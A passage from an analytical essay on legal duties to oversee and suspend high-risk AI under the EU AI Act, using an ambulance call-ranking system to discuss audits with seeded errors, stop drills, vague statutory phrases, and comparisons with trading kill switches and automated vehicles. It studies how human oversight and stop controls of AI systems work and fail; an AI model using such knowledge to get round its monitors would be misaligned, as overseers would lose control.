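Htin would make this a legal duty of the deployer, so a hospital that used diagnostic AI without training its staff in simulated failures would be negligent. He also favours deliberate friction, such as having a judge write down her reasoning before she sees the software's risk score. The ambulance service could similarly have nurses rank a flagged call before they see the system's ranking. That takes longer, so the service might reserve it for the most dangerous symptoms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends individual approval for high-value cases or vulnerable people and monitoring of exceptions for the rest.

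The coding experiment gives the reply some support, since skilled participants caught more defects and the overall catch rate rose after feedback. But training cannot help when the task is impossible, as with software Htin mentions that finds tumours from patterns in an image that no doctor can see. A doctor who has to verify its output can only guess, however much time she has, so the hospital needs another safeguard, such as a second test.

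The ambulance service is in a better position, because a nurse can ring the caller back and ask about the pain. It is reasonable to demand oversight there if the service provides enough nurses. The supervisor should be personally responsible for ignoring an alarm she saw, understood and had the authority to act on. If she was covering two jobs, or had to wait for a manager's permission, the service is responsible.

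### A check for an auditor

An auditor can find out which of these situations exists before a patient dies, using four kinds of evidence.

In a seeded-error test, the auditor takes 50 recorded calls that experienced nurses agree the system ranked dangerously low and adds them to the nurses' review list over a month. The calls must stay out of the live queue so that no crew responds to them. The nurses should know that the service runs such tests, but not which calls are tests. The auditor should avoid adding calls in the days just after an alarm, when people may be unusually alert.

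With 50 seeded errors and a target of catching 90%, the auditor could allow up to nine misses. If each error is caught or missed independently, the binomial distribution gives nurses who really catch 90% about a 2% chance of failing the test, and nurses who catch only 70% about a 4% chance of passing. With only ten seeded errors, the auditor could not separate the two groups nearly as well.

The same calls should go through the automated check separately, because a call that it fails to flag never reaches a nurse. If the check catches 90% of wrong rankings and the nurses catch 90% of those it sends them, the service corrects only 81%. A second nurse should re-examine a sample of ordinary reviews to find rankings that the first nurse approved without thinking and to count correct ones that she changed.

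In a timed stop drill, the clock should start when the alarm sounds, not when somebody presses the button. With the faulty update, 2% of calls are dangerously misranked. Ten extra minutes at the evening peak would expose 14 callers to the fault, and on average 0.3 of them would get a dangerous ranking. If nobody reads the alarm for twelve hours, about 500 callers would be exposed and about ten would get a dangerous ranking. The auditor should record when someone first saw the alarm, when they decided, when every program stopped using the ranking, and when staff sorted the first call by hand.

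At least one drill should take place at night without warning. Suppose the changeover takes six minutes by day but 40 at night because the only manager who may approve it is asleep. In that case the stop control works, but the service has to change who may use it.

**Staffing records.** Reviewing the day's 59 flagged calls should take almost five hours. If the roster gives one nurse two free hours, she has about two minutes per call, regardless of the written procedure. The auditor should compare the roster with the times in the review log, look for runs of approvals that took only a few seconds, and check who covered breaks and sickness. Training records should show that staff have practised with a failing system as well as a working one. The auditor can also ask whether anyone who stopped the ranking was later criticised for slowing dispatch.

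**Alarms and actions.** The auditor lists every alarm from the past year, together with every fault that came to light in some other way, and records what the service did. The results might look like this:

| | Service acted | Service investigated and decided not to act | No recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, real fault | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm, no fault | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real fault, no alarm | 1 | 0 | 3 |

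The service acted on five of the ten real faults. Three of the others triggered no alarm, so better-trained supervisors would have made no difference. In another, somebody investigated but reached the wrong conclusion, and the auditor should read the reasons. In the last, nobody responded to the alarm. The unanswered false alarm did no harm, but the auditor should treat it just as seriously because it was the same lapse.

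The auditor should take the alarm history from the logs, because the service may leave unanswered alarms out of a summary. The service should be able to correct factual errors in the auditor's findings and ask for patients' details to stay private, but it should not be able to block a report that the night drill failed.

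## Writing the duty so that those bound by it know what it demands

An auditor can fairly fault the ambulance service only if the service could have known what the law required. *Legal certainty* is the requirement that people bound by a rule can tell in advance what it demands of them. It matters here because a deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Yet the article's duty to suspend a dangerous system specifies neither how many errors trigger it nor how many hours the deployer has to act.

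### How much vagueness courts tolerate

The Court of Justice of the European Union treats legal certainty as a general principle of EU law. Rules must be clear, precise and predictable in their effects, especially when a breach leads to a penalty. The test still leaves legislators a lot of room. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required countries to penalise pollution caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive didn't define. The Court upheld the directive because national legal systems already used the concept, and explained that it meant an unintentional but patent breach of a duty of care. "Reason to consider" would probably survive a similar challenge, since EU product law has long used phrases like it.

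German constitutional law has a stricter-sounding requirement of definiteness (*Bestimmtheitsgebot*). Under Article 103(2) of the Basic Law, the state may punish an act only if a law defined the offence beforehand. In 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this to the offence of breach of trust, which covers almost anyone who manages another person's money badly. It upheld the offence but told the criminal courts to make it more precise through their case law, and it overturned one conviction because the courts had not properly established the loss. A vague law can therefore be valid in Germany if judges gradually give it firm limits, but the first company that a regulator fines cannot rely on limits that judges have not yet set. A German court that doubted the AI Act's validity would have to refer the question to the Court of Justice, because national courts cannot strike down EU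 law.

American courts can strike down a law as void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Montana once had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars on many of its roads and required only that they be driven at a "reasonable and proper" speed. A patrolman ticketed Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 miles per hour but could not say what speed would have been lawful. The state's Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1998, and the legislature replaced it with numerical speed limits.

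Companies get less protection from vague laws than drivers do. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the US Supreme Court applied a less strict vagueness test to business regulation, partly because a business can study the law and ask the regulator what it means, as an AI company could. Under all three approaches, a duty to stop a dangerous system would probably be valid even if it were much vaguer than a careful drafter would want.

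### When a precise rule is worth writing

Lawyers call a requirement such as "75 miles per hour" a *rule* and one such as "reasonable and proper" a *standard*, here called an "open standard" to avoid confusion with technical standards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the main difference is when someone decides what the law requires. Legislators decide most of what a rule requires in advance, whereas each company has to predict what an open standard requires, and a court decides later.

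A rule is therefore a better investment when many similar cases will arise. Suppose it costs €2 million to research a precise trigger for ambulance ranking systems. Without one, each service spends €20,000 on advice about what "reason to consider" means, and with one it spends €2,000. The rule pays for itself once $n$ services use it, where

$$n \times (20{,}000 - 2{,}000) > 2{,}000{,}000,$$

or $n \ge 112$. It would be worthwhile for a continent's ambulance services but not for an unusual system with twenty users.

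The calculation leaves out mistakes. A fixed number can be wrong for a particular case that an open standard could accommodate. An unclear standard can also make companies too cautious. An ambulance service that fears a fine might suspend a useful ranking whenever it produces an odd result, which would put callers at risk.

### Four disputed phrases

Four phrases in the AI Act each have at least two defensible readings, and the ambulance service or its supplier would build something different under each reading.

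#### "Reason to consider"

Under Article 26(5), the service must act when it has "reason to consider" that the ranking may present a risk. Suppose the daily alarm sounds, and past experience suggests an even chance that the ranking has a fault.

On one reading, the alarm alone gives the service reason to consider that there is a risk. The article requires only that use of the system "may" result in a risk, and the provider's parallel duty in Article 20 distinguishes between considering that a risk exists and having reason to consider it, which suggests that evidence counts even if nobody has drawn a conclusion from it. On this reading, the service would connect the alarm directly to the changeover and accept about two needless changeovers a year.

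On the other reading, a reason exists only once a competent person has looked at the evidence. Not every harm counts as a "risk" under the Act, so somebody has to weigh the danger of the ranking against its benefits. The service would then need a doctor on call, a screen showing the 18 misranked calls side by side, and a time limit of perhaps 30 minutes for the decision.

#### "Without undue delay"

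A deployer with reason to consider that there is a risk "shall, without undue delay, inform" the provider and the authority, "and shall suspend the use of that system". Read literally, "without undue delay" applies to the notices but not to the suspension. The service would then have to suspend use at once, so it would need enough trained staff in the building, day and night, to take over the queue.

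It is just as reasonable to think the legislators meant both steps to happen without undue delay, and that waiting for staff is not undue when the alternative is an unsorted queue. On that reading, the service could keep its manual sorters on call, send chest-pain calls to a nurse in the meantime, and suspend the whole ranking when the last sorter logs on. German lawyers may find this reading natural because their Civil Code defines the equivalent word, *unverzüglich*, as "without culpable hesitation", but that definition would not bind the Court of Justice.

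#### "Safe state"

Under Article 14(4)(e), the stop function must let "the system" come to a halt in a safe state. The software company could take "the system" to mean its own software. It would then build a button that stops new rankings, keeps the current list on the screen and saves the log, and would leave the ambulance service to decide what the dispatchers do next.

But Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety, and callers aren't safe just because the software has halted in an orderly way. If "safe state" includes the people who depend on the system, the company has to design the handover too. Its stop function might open a screen with the quick questions about breathing and bleeding, show how many people are sorting calls, and warn the supervisor if there are too few. As Perez notes, the Act leaves open both what counts as a safe state and who is accountable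 if nobody acts in time.

#### "Effectively overseen"

People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Baum and Laux distinguish an overseer who can change a decision before it takes effect from one who reviews past decisions and can change only future ones. They count the first as real-time oversight even if there is a delay, as long as the decision takes effect only after the review.

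The stricter reading of the Act requires real-time oversight, because Article 14(4)(d) refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation". The software would hold each flagged call for a minute or two while a nurse reviewed it, and the service would need nurses at all hours. The looser reading relies on Article 14(3), which requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk and context. One nurse could then review the previous day's flagged calls each morning and have the company adjust the ranking.

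The stricter reading is more convincing for emergency calls, because a correction made the next morning doesn't help a heart attack patient. Periodic review could be enough for a system that suggests where to park idle ambulances.

### When a company judges its own trigger

Whichever reading is right, the company that has to act is usually the first to judge whether the duty applies. Because it also pays for acting, it has a reason to prefer the more convenient reading.

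The rule for acting on a single call can estimate how much difference this makes. Suppose that leaving a faulty ranking on does four times as much harm as a needless changeover. The service should then switch if the probability of a fault is above $1/(1+4)$, or 20%. Now suppose the service bears the whole cost of a needless changeover but only 30% of the harm from a fault, because many victims never sue. Its own interest is served by waiting until the probability exceeds

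$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.3 \times 4} \approx 45\%.$$

If the evidence points to a 30% chance of a fault, the service should switch, but it saves money by deciding that it doesn't yet have "reason to consider" a risk. A manager can delay the switch without lying, just by asking for one more day of data.

An objective test helps because a court can later ask what a competent service would have concluded. But a case reaches court only if someone has been hurt and has sued, or an authority has investigated. Recording every decision not to act makes this later review more feasible.

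A stronger remedy is to make the company choose its trigger before it knows when the trigger will be inconvenient. The service could file its alarm level with the authority in advance and have the software apply it. Other people could also activate some triggers. For example, if five crews report a dangerous ranking on the same day, the service would have to respond in writing even if its supervisor saw no problem. Sending every alarm straight to the authority would go further, but the service might then set its alarm level so high that alarms rarely sounded.

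### Three areas where the law is exact

#### Trading algorithms

Investment firms in the EU must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue they use. This is the "kill functionality" in Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*. Firms must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise they could not cancel selectively.

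The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), the same regulation as adopted before it was numbered, sets several exact requirements. Monitoring systems must generate a real-time alert within five seconds of the relevant event. Once a year, firms must test their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If a trading strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must disable itself until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm chooses that number but must do so in advance, so nobody can raise it during a crisis by arguing that the situation is still normal.

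The five-second deadline is based on what is technically possible. According to a recital in the sister regulation for trading venues, available on EUR-Lex, alerts must come as close to instantly as technology allows "and therefore within no more than five seconds". An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second could still send 5,000 before an alert that meets the deadline appears, which is one reason the rules also require automatic limits on orders before they reach the market.

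The regulation is much less exact about the response to an alert. Firms must take remedial action "as soon as possible", which, under a recital, depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expenditure. The collapse of the American firm Knight Capital suggests that the time between alert and action matters more than the time taken to raise the alert. On August 1, 2012, faulty software lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At that average rate, a five-second delay would have cost less than $1 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automated emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them.

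Cancelling orders also leaves completed trades in place. The regulation requires firms to plan for managing the resulting positions and to be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading, but it sets no numerical standard for either.

#### Lane-keeping cars

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. If the system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over, and make the prompt more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which normally means braking gently to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not begin until ten seconds after the first prompt, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

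The regulation is also exact about the driver. The system must ask the driver to take over if they have left the seat for more than one second. It must treat them as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. After a minimum-risk manoeuvre, nobody can reactivate the system until the engine has been switched off and on again.

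That last condition is easy to verify, but meeting it doesn't show that the fault has gone. Similarly, the ten seconds guarantee the driver some time but not necessarily enough, so a separate provision requires "sufficient time" for a safe takeover. At 130 km/h, a car that keeps its speed travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, then needs about another 160 to stop at the regulation's preferred gentle braking rate.

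The drafters also kept open standards wherever they could not list every situation. In conditions that the specific provisions don't cover, the system must perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". It must complete a lane change "without undue delay", a phrase that also causes problems in the AI Act. The manufacturer declares which situations lead to a takeover request and which failures start the manoeuvre immediately. Unlike a deployer under Article 26(5), it makes these decisions before the car goes on sale, and an independent technical service assesses the system.

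There is little experience on the road to check these numbers against. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service, found that Germany had approved only two such systems, from Mercedes-Benz and BMW. Both companies said in early 2026 that they were dropping the feature from new models, and press reports attributed this to high costs and weak demand.

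#### The supervisor of a driverless vehicle

Germany's rules for driverless vehicles specify roles more exactly than numbers. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has required a *technical supervisor*, defined as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve manoeuvres it proposes. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, the supervisor is liable under general tort law for a careless breach of the monitoring duties. The injured person has to prove that the supervisor was careless, whereas the law presumes that an ordinary driver was at fault.

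The Act also defines a *minimal-risk state*, in which the vehicle has stopped in the safest possible place and switched on its hazard lights, to give passengers and others the greatest possible safety in the traffic conditions. The vehicle must enter this state if it develops a relevant fault, reaches the edge of its approved area or loses its radio link. Passengers can also trigger this state. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter the minimal-risk state instead.

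A programmer can test for a lost radio link more easily than for "the safest possible place". The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian was trying to reach a safer place to stop. As of April 27, 2026, no vehicle in Germany had the operating permit required for driverless use, so German practice can't yet show how well the definition works.

In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the German digital industry association Bitkom also calls the full inspection these rules require every 90 days disproportionate, because the vehicles diagnose themselves continuously. Bitkom's members would save money if the requirement were dropped, and self-diagnosis can miss a fault in the diagnostic system itself. But Bitkom is right that a fixed interval treats a vehicle that runs all day the same as one that rarely leaves the depot.

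#### Why the ambulance service is harder

| System | Trigger | Who can verify the trigger | After the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading algorithm | An order or position breaks a set limit | Anyone with the trading log | No open orders, but completed trades remain |
| Lane-keeping car | The driver does not respond for ten seconds | A test engineer with a clock | A stationary car with its hazard lights on |
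| Driverless vehicle | A fault, a lost link or the edge of the approved area | Mostly the vehicle's own instruments | A stationary vehicle in the safest place it could reach |
| Ambulance ranking | Too many rankings are dangerously low | Nurses, who may disagree | People have to sort the queue |

Instruments can mostly detect the triggers for the first three systems, but recognising a wrong ranking takes medical judgement. If the ranking system is stopped, somebody still has to do its work.

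Burton and colleagues call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify the "semantic gap". They trace it to unpredictable surroundings, complex systems and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. The UN regulation takes this approach by allowing drivers to activate lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The ambulance service could similarly have an exact rule for adults with chest pain and an open standard for rarer complaints. If it restricts what the system does, and not only what the exact rule covers, the system becomes less useful, as Burton and colleagues say of cars.

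### Ways to make the duty clearer

*Harmonised standards* are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Nannini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, had not yet reached public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The standards bodies aimed to finish in the last quarter of 2026 and planned to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote.

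Such a standard could clarify "safe state" and "effectively overseen", which are design requirements. It would do less to clarify "reason to consider" and "without undue delay", because the presumption for high-risk systems covers their design and not the deployer's duty to suspend them.

The main danger is that a standard will require paperwork in place of the capability itself. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 requires people to be *able* to override a system, but a regulator can observe only that the company assigned and trained someone. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Clinicians could make such errors even if their clinic had assigned and trained them correctly. A standard for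 oversight should therefore require a test with planted errors as well as a training certificate.

Official guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct. A firm asked ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, whether a single button had to cancel every order. ESMA replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that no such button was required, but that a single decision by the firm had to be able to withdraw all orders or any subset of them. The answer came about six months before the trading rules applied, so firms could still change their designs. It also preserved the rule's purpose without dictating the software. The Commission could answer the question about partial suspension of an ambulance ranking in the same way.

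However, guidance does not bind the courts. An ambulance service that followed it could still lose in court if a judge interpreted Article 26(5) differently, although its reliance on the guidance should count in its favour when an authority sets a fine.

An authority could instead approve each service's thresholds individually. A single national alarm threshold would suit neither a rural service with 50 calls a day nor one with 1,000. In Germany, authorities individually approve the areas where driverless vehicles may operate. The statute doesn't specify what such an area must look like, so the transport ministry published an assessment guide in 2024 to help the authorities decide consistently. But an authority often has to judge a proposed threshold using the applicant's own data, and it may be reluctant to admit later that a number it approved was too high. Approvals should therefore expire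 after a year or a major update, and the authority should see the raw review records.

Under a *safe harbour*, the law treats a company as having complied if it takes specified steps, which protects the company more than an approval does. Companies find this attractive, but it also gives them a reason to meet a numerical threshold while ignoring its purpose. Suppose a law protects any service that suspends its ranking after nurses confirm 18 dangerous errors in a day. A service could have its nurses review only 17 flagged calls a day, so that it would never reach 18 however bad the ranking became, and it would save more than three hours of nursing time a day. A safe harbour should protect a company only if it honestly carried out the monitoring that the threshold relies on and had no other evidence of danger.

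Computer scientists have tried for decades to remove ambiguity by writing law in formal logic. In 1986, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act as a logic program. For the ambulance service, a simple rule might be

$$\text{suspend} \leftarrow (\text{errors} \ge 18) \land (\text{staff} \ge 8).$$

Writing the rule this way reveals that it doesn't specify what to do when there are 18 errors but only seven staff. A program can search thousands of combinations for such gaps, which human drafters easily miss.

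*Law at the Speed of AI* goes further and proposes legal instruments that software evaluates while an AI agent is acting. It distinguishes deterministic clauses from those that need semantic evaluation (interpreting what words or events mean), and lists drafting among the limits of its approach. Logic can't determine whether a ranking was dangerous. Somebody still has to supply the number of errors, and if a language model does, the rule is only as reliable as the model. Formal logic is therefore most useful for deadlines, permissions and recipients, and for checking that the parts of a clause fit together.

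### A clause for the ambulance service

The following clause combines an exact trigger with an open one. It could appear in a regulation or in the service's operating licence, but it could not relax the duties in the AI Act.

1. **Owner.** The ambulance service owes this duty. It must always have a supervisor on shift who may carry out the duty without asking permission.
2. **Trigger.** The service must act when (a) its nurses have confirmed 18 dangerous rankings in one calendar day, or (b) a competent supervisor who knew everything its staff knew would conclude that the ranking may be endangering callers. A ranking is dangerous if the reviewing nurse would have placed the call at least two levels higher. If the nurses review only some of the day's flagged calls, the limit of 18 falls in proportion.
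3. **Action.** The supervisor must move all dispatchers to manual sorting and confirm that no other program is using the ranking.
4. **Deadline.** The changeover must be complete within 30 minutes of the trigger.
5. **Recipients.** Within one hour of the trigger, the service must tell the software company and the authority what it found and whether the ranking has stopped.
6. **Restart.** The medical director may restart the ranking, giving written reasons, after the repaired version has ranked live calls for three days without dispatchers seeing the results, and nurses have reviewed every flagged call and confirmed fewer than 40 dangerous rankings.

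The proportional limit removes the incentive to skip reviews. If nurses reviewed only half the flagged calls, the alarm level would fall to nine, and a healthy system would trigger the alarm on about 4% of days instead of 0.5%. The service would then face roughly 15 needless changeovers a year, which would be more trouble than reviewing all the calls.

#### Infants with sepsis

Suppose an update makes the system put two infants a day with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the bottom of the queue. The automated check flags both calls and the nurses recognise both errors, so the average number of confirmed errors rises from nine to eleven a day. The chance of reaching 18 on any given day is about 3%, so the exact trigger would take a month on average to operate. By then, about 60 infants would have been misranked.

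The open trigger is supposed to cover this, and by the third day it probably should. But the two calls may go to different nurses on different shifts, each of whom sees one mistake among several. Because the clause treats the nurses' knowledge as combined, the service would be in breach even though none of its staff had noticed the pattern. Its lawyers would argue that no real supervisor could have seen the pattern, and the parties would again dispute what "competent" means.

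The drafter could add a third trigger that requires action after a single infant with suspected sepsis is ranked last, but that would solve this problem only for the conditions someone thought to list.

#### A storm

The clause fails in the opposite direction when a storm triples the number of calls to 3,000 in a day. If the nurses kept up, a ranking system working as well as ever would produce about 27 confirmed dangerous rankings. The alarm would almost certainly sound, and the supervisor would have 30 minutes to switch to manual sorting.

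At four minutes a call, eight people, enough for a normal evening, can sort 120 calls an hour. The storm brings an average of 125 calls an hour and a peak of 250, and the peak would need at least 17 people. With eight, the queue would grow by 130 callers an hour at the peak unless the service broke the law.

Counting errors per 1,000 calls would prevent the false alarm, but not the harm if the ranking did fail during a storm. To prevent that harm, the supervisor needs permission to keep part of the ranking in use while nurses take the most dangerous calls. If the permission covered any "exceptional demand", the service could invoke it every busy Friday. It would be better to allow it only when calls in the past hour exceeded twice the usual number for that time of day, and to require a notice to the authority each time the supervisor used it.
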